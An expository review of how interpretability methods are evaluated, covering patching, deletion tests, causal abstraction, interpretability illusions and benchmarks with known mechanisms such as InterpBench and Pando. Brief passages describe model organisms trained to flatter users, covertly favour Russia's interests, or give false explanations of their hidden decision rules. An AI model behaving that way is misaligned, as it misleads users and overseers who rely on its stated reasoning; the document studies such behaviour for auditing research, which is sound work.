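Aswal and colleagues argue that latent thoughts can influence a model's output to any degree, depending on the model and the task. Earlier studies examined whether a model uses its latent thoughts or bypasses them.

Part of their evidence comes from patching. They ran each problem, then ran a partner problem with a different answer (the corrupted run) and restored representations from the first run. For Coconut on arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts reduced the corrupted run's average error from 10.16 to 3.17, a recovery of about 0.69. Restoring the whole prompt instead recovered about 0.52. On the puzzles, restoring the thoughts recovered almost nothing, while restoring the prompt recovered about 0.90. Restoring Perturbed Coconut's thoughts recovered about 0.64 on arithmetic, even though that model does better without them, so thoughts can evidently have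 a strong influence that makes the answers worse.

They also looked for the directions within each thought along which a small change would most affect the model's error. On the puzzles, about 12 of Coconut's 768 directions accounted for nearly all of this sensitivity. Erasing them left accuracy at 98.0%, but multiplying the thoughts' components along them by 100 changed 34% of the answers, compared with about 1% for random directions. On arithmetic, erasing the sensitive directions cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 34.6%.

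The amplification result shows that the puzzle-solving models' thoughts can affect their answers, and Aswal and colleagues take this to mean that the thoughts retain some influence. But multiplying the thoughts by 10 changed only 0.2% of the answers, and multiplying them by 100 takes the model far outside anything it normally encounters. Aswal and colleagues suspect such an effect in a Llama version of the pause model, whose answers changed only at the largest factor. The losses of 0, 5, 16 and 28 points in the table are better evidence for degrees of use, because they were measured without amplifying anything.

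Removal and patching don't always give the same result. In the Llama version of Coconut, removing the thoughts lowered the arithmetic score by 21 points, but restoring them in a corrupted run recovered only about 0.20. The model may need both the right thoughts and the right prompt, as with the head and the word "Peace" in the Nobel example. All these models are small and use only six thoughts, so the results are weak evidence of how much a larger latent reasoning model would depend on its thoughts.

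Interventions can produce representations unlike those the model forms naturally, and amplification is an extreme case. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three common ways of altering representations, including sparse autoencoders and patching along the difference between two averages. All three produced representations that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other. This can happen even when the model's behaviour changes exactly as predicted, so the model may be producing the expected output through a computation it never performs on its own.

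### Deleting what a heat map highlights

Researchers usually test an attribution method by intervening on the input. If the pixels that a heat map ranks highest matter to the model's answer, covering them should quickly lower the model's score for that answer. In the deletion test, a researcher covers pixels in order from highest-ranked to lowest, records the score at each step, and computes the area under the curve of scores. The smaller the area, the more faithful the heat map is judged to be. The insertion test starts from a fully covered image and uncovers the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

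Deleting pixels from an image means replacing them with something else. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using replacements such as black, the average colour, blur-like local averages and random noise. The ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on the replacement, so anyone could make a favoured method look good by choosing a replacement that suits it.

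They prove that this happens even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and value 1, and another has weight 1 and value 5. Replacing them with zero changes the score by 3 and 5, so the second pixel ranks higher. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the score by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first ranks higher. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input therefore do better when pixels are replaced with zero, while plain gradients do better when noise is added. The two replacements estimate different quantities, so neither ranking is mistaken.

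The insertion test gave much more stable rankings, but for a bad reason. It starts from an image unlike anything in the training data, and about 80% of its score came from steps where the image was still unlike that data. The test therefore mostly measures how quickly a method makes the image resemble the training data. Among the replacements Picard and colleagues tried, those that removed more information also made the images less like the training data.

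Filling the gap with a realistic picture from an image generator doesn't solve this. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heat map highlights the snow, but when the snow is removed, the generator fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the picture shows a husky outdoors. The classifier's score stays high, so the heat map fails the test even though it is correct. They propose computing a replacement image for each model that brings the activations in the layer before the output as close to zero as possible. This gave a better balance between removing information and keeping the input natural for the model, though an image computed to be empty for one classifier isn't empty for another.

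Text has the same difficulty. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the highest-ranked fifth of the words and remove the rest, then compute

retention = (score with only those words − score for an empty text) / (score for the full text − score for an empty text)

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text 0.50, a difference of 0.28. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the score is 0.72, which is 0.22 above the empty text, so the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If words from other reviews replace the removed words, the score is 0.61 and the retention 0.39.

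Both figures need a comparison, because any two words might retain something. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare the highlighted words with 50 random sets of the same size. Here the highlighted words do better 92% of the time with deletion and 68% of the time with filler words.

They applied this to seven language models on four tasks. In 5 of 28 comparisons for heat maps based on attention, changing the replacement moved the win rate across their 55% threshold for positive evidence. The most extreme case was a Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with filler words. For a Qwen model on the same task, both rates were about 77%, which is much better evidence. In 18 of 56 cases under deletion, the highlighted words lost to random ones more often than not. Some of these were practically ties, at rates such as 49.4%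 and 49.6%, but several gradient-based maps did far worse because they highlighted words like "a" at the start of the sentence.

Raw deletion scores don't show such failures. In a separate test on the steps of written reasoning, removing the steps marked as important often damaged the output badly, with a score of 0.95 out of 1 in one case. But in that case, removing the marked steps did more damage than removing random ones only 19% of the time, so removing almost any steps would have caused similar damage.

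*Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) describes current evaluation as fragmented and hard to calibrate, and proposes combining such perturbation tests into a single measure. A single number would make methods easier to compare, but the separate results are more useful for judging one heat map, because an average would hide warning signs like the gap between 86.4% and 42.6%.

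### Patterns that predict without causing

Some researchers doubt that a measure should have to capture something the model uses. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) argue that we can use a measure to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the model relies on what was measured.

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also correctly nested, so a model could score perfectly by counting or by checking the nesting. To find out which rule each model had learned, they tested it on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but incorrect nesting.

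Some models had attention heads that reliably distinguished positions where more parentheses had closed than opened. These heads were visible on ordinary strings, and their presence predicted how a model behaved on unfamiliar ones. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule, and 68% of those that followed the rule had such a head.

Li and colleagues then made every head give equal attention to each position. Some models with these heads became worse at applying the nesting rule, as one would expect if the heads implemented it, but others became better. Their heads, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching, were associated with the rule across the population of models but apparently suppressed it within the individual model. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

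Fever is a familiar example. It predicts an infection and probably helps to fight it, so lowering the fever would be a poor test of whether it was a useful symptom.

The suppression result depends on how Li and colleagues classify the heads. It appears when they classify heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, but a quarter of the sign-matching heads behaved differently on ordinary strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, which is the information the prediction uses, ablating either type of head tended to reduce use of the nesting rule. The claim that a pattern can suppress the rule it predicts is therefore less secure than the claim that a pattern can predict a rule without being needed for it.

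A second experiment supports the weaker claim. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. The correct rule for this task depends on grammatical structure, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb. An attention pattern on ordinary sentences again predicted which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar ones. Ablating the attention heads that produced this pattern changed the models' use of the correct rule by less than one percentage point on average.

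The parentheses models also show how much an ablation's effect depends on the inputs. Flattening attention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on the unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. A researcher who ablated these heads on ordinary strings alone might have concluded that they did nothing, when other components may have been compensating for their loss.

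Li and colleagues show that models with the pattern tend to generalise in a certain way. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, this is an associational claim about a population of models. It can help someone decide which of several models to trust on new data, but it gives no reason to expect that strengthening the pattern would improve a model, or that the pattern describes how any one model reaches its answers.

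The measure also has to predict behaviour better than simpler predictors do. When Li and colleagues tested on models trained with familiar settings, the settings alone (depth, width and a training penalty on large weights) predicted the rule better than the heads did, scoring 0.95 against 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. For combinations of settings absent from the data, the score fell to 0.54 for the settings and 0.73 for the heads, so the heads added information where it was most needed. But Li and colleagues could find the association only because they had many models whose behaviour on the unfamiliar data they could check. An auditor with a single large model lacks such a set of models, and Li and colleagues present their result as a proof of concept.

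## Checking whether a different explanation fits equally well

A good score on an intervention test shows that an explanation fits, but not that it is the only one that does. Suppose a researcher ablates everything in a model except a few attention heads, and the model can still do a task. Other heads might pass the same test, and the researcher will only find out by looking for them.

### Two routes to one output

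*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a very small model with this problem. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X, and either component alone would be enough to produce it.

The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside the circuit, here by setting it to 0, and checks whether the output stays the same. For the circuit {A}, the test sets B to 0. The output then equals A, which equals X, so {A} passes perfectly. {B} does too, for the same reason, and so does {A, B}, because nothing is left to ablate. Only the empty circuit fails, since it outputs 0 when X is 1.

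Preferring the smallest circuit leaves {A} and {B} tied and rules out the only circuit that includes both routes. More data can't break the tie because swapping A and B doesn't change the model, so any rule that treats the two components alike must rank {A} and {B} equally.

Setting A or B to 1 does distinguish between the circuits. If a circuit is correct, changing a component it leaves out has no effect, which gives the following predictions.

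| | Output for X = 0 and X = 1 | With A set to 1 | With B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual model | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| {A} | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| {B} | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| {A, B} | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Setting A to 1 rules out {B}, and setting B to 1 rules out {A}. Someone who accepted {A} would expect disabling A to stop the behaviour, but B would still produce it.

### Interchange interventions

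Setting A to 1 gives it the value it would have had if X had been 1. An interchange intervention does this for any model. As in activation patching, the researcher copies an internal value from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. The researcher also makes the same swap in a proposed algorithm and compares the two outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is

IIA = pairs of inputs for which the model and the algorithm agree after the swap / all pairs tested

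A common test task shows two pairs of objects and asks whether both pairs match or both don't. One algorithm checks the left pair, then the right pair, and compares the results. Suppose the base input is "circle, circle, star, star". Both pairs match, so the answer is yes. In the source input, "circle, square, star, star", the left pair doesn't match. Copying the result "left pair doesn't match" from the source run into the base run changes the algorithm's answer to no. The researcher then does the same in the network, copying the numbers that supposedly hold this result. If the network's answer also changes to no, this combination of base and source counts as a success.

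This measure is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out for neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). A simple algorithm is an abstraction of a network if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects.

IIA can separate the circuits in the two-route model, which the ablation test could not. But it scores one proposed algorithm at a time, so even if one scores 100%, a different algorithm could also score 100%.

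### Counting the alternatives in small networks

Nobody can list all the explanations of a large model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses networks small enough to search completely. The first example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them reproduced the output perfectly.

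They then looked for logical operations that each neuron in a circuit could be performing, and there were often several. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If anything above 0.3 counts as "on", the neuron computes OR, but if the threshold is 0.7, it computes AND. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

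Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 distinct matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

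These counts probably overstate the disagreement. The OR and AND readings in the example above are both true of the same neuron, and some circuits may contain others, as {A, B} contains {A}. The test also ruled out most candidates in another XOR network of the same size, where only four of 56 formulas matched perfectly. But this still doesn't show which of the four the network uses.

It is unclear how far this applies to large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute more logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. Large models do many things at once, so they might have fewer explanations per behaviour than their size suggests. But in a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

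### Maps that can match any algorithm

A language model may spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers often look for it in new coordinates. They apply a reversible map to the representation, swap some of the resulting numbers for those from the source run, and map the result back. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a map by adjusting it until the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible. DAS normally uses a linear map, in effect a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

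Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction the test is empty. If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different representations;
- some representation at each layer leads to each possible output;
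- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the map can then act as a lookup table. It can identify the input from the representation, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and return a representation that makes the network produce that output.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also got high scores from networks that don't. On the task with two pairs of objects, they used a small three-layer network. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that its comparisons of the pairs are easiest to find in earlier layers. With flexible nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so this apparent difference between layers disappeared. The most flexible maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights, although guessing would already get many answers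 right because the task has only two possible answers.

They also used the task from the earlier example in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver's name came first or second. On Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task, nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100%. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, while the linear map's score rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

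The flexible maps scored poorly when the training and test sentences used different names, so they had apparently memorised something about the names. Ordinary held-out sentences had not revealed this, because the maps scored 100% on them. A researcher who claims that a variable records the order of names should therefore test it on names that were not used in training.

### A patch that opens an unused route

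Even a map restricted to a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that turns its input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and then outputs

0 × first number + 2 × second number + 1 × third number

The output always equals x, and x reaches the output only through the third number. The first number varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

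Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5, where the representation is (5, 0, 5), into a run with x = 1, where it is (1, 0, 1). Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. If the researcher instead patches along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two numbers, the patch has to raise their sum from 1 to 5. It does this by adding 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output one would expect if the direction carried the input, but the patch produced it by turning a difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, into a change in the second, which the network never normally uses.

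Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. They used DAS to find a direction that records which name came first, once inside the feed-forward step of layer 8 and once in the full representation after that layer. Earlier research had found that this feed-forward step contributes little to the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured by the difference between the two names' logits. A figure of 100% means the preference disappeared on average, and a negative figure means it grew.

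| What they patched | Feed-forward step | Full representation |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part with no effect downstream | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the numbers at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward step, removing the part that should not matter eliminates most of the effect, and patching everything doesn't help. In the full representation, all three patches work. The comparison is slightly uneven. Every direction in the full representation can affect something later, so Makelov and colleagues removed only the part that doesn't affect the queries of three attention heads known to matter for this task.

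Such directions are easy to find because the feed-forward step compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, which leaves at least 2,304 independent directions with no effect on its output. DAS can take one of these directions that differs between the two kinds of sentence and combine it with a direction that could change the output but normally doesn't. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect when they gave the feed-forward step random weights. This suggests that the step's position between the heads that write the information and the heads that read it is enough for such a direction to exist.

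The same pattern appeared in a larger GPT-2 when patching activations to change a fact, for example to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching along one direction often changed the answer, but patching the whole feed-forward activation had a negligible effect. This may explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

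### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that removing the ineffective part of a direction also makes good directions look bad. In their example, the third number in the three-number network plainly carries the signal, and patching it changes the output from 1 to 5. After they remove the part of this direction that has no effect on the output, patching raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original change.

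This result depends on how they scale the direction. The vector left after the removal, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is less than one unit long, and they patch with it at that length. Makelov and colleagues define the check as patching along the whole line through this vector. That adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the representation and raises the output by 2 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 4, from 1 to 5, so both the good direction and the misleading one keep their full effect. The check can't tell them apart in this network because it has a single output, so only one line can affect it, and both directions reduce to that line. The check can do better in GPT-2, where the feed-forward step has 768 outputs.

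Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward step had an IIA of only 4.2%. They regularly see much higher scores, such as about 85% in their study of the Alpaca model, and would treat 4.2% as a failure to find anything. This is a fair objection for this direction, since anyone relying on IIA would have rejected it. But Makelov and colleagues had already argued that IIA is too strict here, because a single component rarely changes the answer alone, while three components with this effect would change it together. Wu and colleagues' objection is also weaker against the patches to facts, which often did change the model's answer.

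The deeper disagreement is about whether these directions are illusions at all. Wu and colleagues consider them discoveries about how the network represents information, because one network can compute the same thing in several ways at once, as in x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues concede that in rotated coordinates their misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and that the feed-forward step might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. But their argument implies that nearly every feed-forward step between two communicating components would contain such a pair, which they find implausible.

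Which side is right depends partly on what the explanation is for. A direction that reliably changes the output is useful to someone who wants to control the model, even if it works through a route the model never uses on its own. An auditor who wants to know how the model reached its answer in an ordinary run needs evidence that the route was active in that run.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The most direct remedy is to intervene in more ways. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. With the two-route model, the researcher knows in advance which intervention will reveal the second route. In a large model, a second route may become active only on certain inputs, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions would expose it. Testing many kinds of intervention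 also takes more data.

For patched directions, Makelov and colleagues recommend working with the full representation, because everything the model has computed at that position must pass through it. They also recommend checking which components write to the direction and which read from it, not just the final output.

Restricting the maps makes a high score harder to get by accident. In the Pythia experiment, the linear maps' scores followed the model's progress much better than the flexible maps' scores. But a linear map finds only what the model stores linearly, and there is evidence that models store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues find the linear result intuitively appealing but say they can't formally justify preferring it. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. A reasonable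 compromise is to report scores for several levels of flexibility, each beside the same kind of map's score on a network with random weights.

We can't always choose between explanations by simplicity, since some, like {A} and {B}, are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra component is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation.

When several explanations remain, an honest researcher reports all of them. For the two-route model and the ablation test, the researcher would say that either A or B is enough and that the test can't show which one the model relies on. Listing every explanation is impractical when there are 45,543, and in a large model nobody can produce the full list. The researcher can still report what the known explanations have in common and where they differ.

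If two explanations of a model predict the same output under every intervention that anyone plans to make, researchers don't need to choose between them yet. Physicists similarly use whichever of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics is convenient, because the two describe the world differently but predict the same observations. If the explanations of the model predict different outputs for some intervention, the researcher can run it to see which explanation is wrong.

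## Testing the method on models whose workings are known

When several explanations of a model fit the evidence, researchers can't look up the right one. But they can test the method on a constructed model, one built or trained so that its decision rule or mechanism is known in advance. If the method misses the known answer, or supports a different answer just as strongly, its results on other models deserve less trust.

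### A microprocessor as a test animal

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip at every level, and a simulation gives the state of its 3,510 transistors at every moment. They studied the chip while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

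"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed single transistors from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, so a researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude that it had a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors actually carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, that aren't specific to any game. The intervention was cleaner than any possible in a brain, and its result was correct, but it gave the wrong idea of what the transistor does.

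Recordings were misleading in a similar way. A few transistors switched on at rates closely tied to the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting it. They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal. With it, they correctly found that the chip's registers influence its accumulator, but for Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

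Jonas and Kording call their use of these methods naive. Starting a game engages many of the chip's functions at once, and they think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Still, they could spot each of these errors only because they already knew how the chip worked, and they recommend testing methods on systems like this before trusting them on brains.

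### Ways to obtain a known answer

The most direct way to get a neural network with a known mechanism is to write one. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, so every weight has a known purpose. One program returns, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "x a x x" it returns 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The compiled network marks every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks.

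Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and activations. They also never store several features in the same few numbers, which trained networks seem to do. A method that works on compiled networks may depend on these properties.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train networks to contain a chosen circuit. They assign each variable in a program to particular attention heads or feed-forward steps. During training, they apply the same interchange intervention to the program and the network, and penalise the network when the two outputs differ.

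This penalty alone doesn't stop components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the network outputs A + B − C. Component A is assigned to the program and equals 3x + 2, while B and C both equal x and normally cancel out. For x = 1 the output is 5. Copying A from a run with x = 5 changes it to 17, as it should. But copying B from that run gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, even though B is supposed to be outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which applies whenever swapping a component outside the circuit changes the output. They trained each of their main networks until it passed every swap of both kinds on validation data.

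Gupta and colleagues' collection has 86 networks. One contains a simplified version of the circuit for sentences about John and Mary, and the rest are based on compiled programs. For each network, researchers know which components carry which variable, but not how a component computes it. This knowledge also depends on the kind of intervention used in training. When Gupta and colleagues set components outside the circuit to zero, the output still changed. This may only reflect a known weakness of zero ablation, but they acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct.

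For larger models, researchers usually plant a known behaviour by fine-tuning, without knowing the mechanism that produces it. They call the resulting models model organisms, a term borrowed from biology. In Pando, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, the planted behaviour is a rule for making decisions, so researchers know which facts in the input a decision depends on. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 broader behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and they know only the behaviour. Researchers apply the same idea when they test verbalizers on invented people and sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known features.

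The constructed model must be able to test the claim being made. For example, someone might claim that a sentiment probe's accuracy shows what a model uses to judge film reviews. A researcher could fine-tune a copy of the model to answer "positive" whenever a review is longer than 20 words, and check that the copy ignores sentiment. If the probe still detected sentiment with 90% accuracy in this copy, its accuracy would not show what the model uses. Running the probe on a compiled network that counts letters would not test this claim.

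### Recovering known circuits

Before InterpBench, researchers compared methods for finding circuits mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be incomplete. Two of these methods are ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, and Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts the model can do without. They did about equally well in those comparisons, but ACDC was clearly better on 16 InterpBench networks (p ≈ 0.0004).

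The way Gupta and colleagues made the networks may have contributed to this result. Gradients in these networks are very small, perhaps because training continued until the networks passed every swap, and small gradients hamper methods that rely on them. One method that averages gradients over several steps still did about as well as ACDC.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared more methods in *MIB*, mostly on ordinary models whose true circuits nobody knows. For these, they measured how far a circuit's behaviour was from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes. They also trained one network with a known circuit for the task with John and Mary, which let them measure how often a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Guessing would score about 0.5.

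| Method for ranking connections | Known circuit (higher is better) | Same task in GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate of patching, with values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimate of patching, with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Gradient estimate averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |

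Patching each connection separately gave the best circuits in GPT-2 but did worse than random scores at identifying the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, or that effects measured one connection at a time do not add up. A single constructed network is not enough to rank methods, but the table shows that a method can score very well on matching behaviour in one model and fail to find the mechanism in another.

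In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the usual faithfulness score, which compares outputs after replacing everything outside the circuit. They took the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks and made altered versions of the same size by swapping some components or connections for others from outside the circuit. Then they checked whether the version that more often gave the full model's answers on new inputs also scored better.

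When the replacement values came from other inputs, the score wrongly ranked an altered circuit above the known one in at most 9.3% of comparisons for any network. On average, those altered circuits matched the model's answers less than half a percentage point below the rate for the known circuit. When the replacement values were zeros, the error rate reached 77.2% in one network. In another, the wrongly ranked circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the known circuit did. These networks are known to behave badly when values are replaced with zeros, and Geng and colleagues' test of behaviour uses values from other inputs, so the comparison favours that kind of replacement. Even so, a researcher who used zeros here would often have discarded the right circuit.

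After finding the right components, researchers must still explain what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) adds written descriptions of 163 components in 84 partly artificial circuits, so that researchers can check verbal explanations against them. Language-model agents proposed explanations and tested them with interventions. They recovered many useful explanations, though none of the four underlying models was best throughout.

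Mueller and colleagues also tested ways of finding a single variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They used interchange interventions to compare each model with a simple algorithm. In a Llama model answering easy science questions, distributed alignment search succeeded in 74% of swaps, averaged over layers, compared with 69% for swapping selected neurons and 55% for swapping selected features from a sparse autoencoder. The algorithm is only a hypothesis about how an ordinary model works, so a low score could mean that the model works differently. But all three methods were tested against the same hypothesis, and the sparse autoencoder's features did no better than neurons.

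According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), later entries to this benchmark improved substantially by using nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible enough maps can match a model to almost any algorithm, so part of this improvement may not reflect the model. For the task with John and Mary, the benchmark's private test set uses names absent from the public data, which should expose maps that have only memorised names.

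### Pando's hidden rules

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters, for Pando. Each copy uses ten facts to answer one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Its hidden rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of those facts. For instance, a model might answer yes for used cars under $40,000 and new cars over $60,000, and ignore the other eight facts. Zhong and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of new examples.

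A third of the models learned only to give the decision. Another third also learned to give a true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". The rest learned to give a reason taken from a different rule that used none of the same facts.

An agent then had to predict each model's decisions. It received ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool run on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule based on this material, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 further inputs. The score was the share of decisions predicted correctly.

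### Ruling out prompting

The three kinds of training deal with a problem that Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If an auditor uses a sparse autoencoder to discover a model's hidden rule, but the model would have stated the rule when asked, the discovery is no evidence that the autoencoder was useful. To measure what the tool adds, one has to compare an auditor who uses it with one who can question the model but not look inside.

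They express this as a bound. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor given the material in brackets and X. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The last term contains the conditional mutual information, which is how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision, Y, for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. If it is 0.02 (in natural-log units), the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation already gives the complete rule, no tool can add information about Y, so none can raise that accuracy.

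The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore the tool. The proof of the right-hand one starts from the best predictor, which always picks the more likely answer. Seeing the tool's output changes the probability of "yes", and the gain in accuracy cannot exceed the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, puts an upper limit on that change in terms of the information gained.

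The bound applies to the best possible predictor, and real agents predict less well. A tool that adds no information could therefore still help an agent, perhaps by highlighting a pattern it had missed in the ten examples. The results need another baseline to account for this, which Zhong and colleagues provide in the last row of the table below.

| What the predictor used besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
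|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Knowledge that the rule is a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

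Relevance patching refines gradient methods by changing how gradients pass back through the network. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to representations from earlier layers to see which tokens score highest. Circuit tracing follows influences between learned features, from the input to the answer.

Asking models to explain themselves was the most accurate method when they answered truthfully (81.8%), but when their explanations were false, it was less accurate (73.1%) than using the examples alone. Among models that gave no explanation, relevance patching raised accuracy by 4.7 points and plain gradients by 2.9, while the other internal tools were slightly below the baseline. Relevance patching helped most when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, its advantage was about ten points for models that gave false explanations or none.

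The program in the last row has no access to the model's internals and does not use a language model. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps the ones that fit the ten examples, and combines their predictions by vote. For models with false explanations it scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching. The comparison favours the program, because an auditor would not normally know what form the hidden rule takes. But the result suggests that an agent could achieve a good part of the improvement just by using the examples better.

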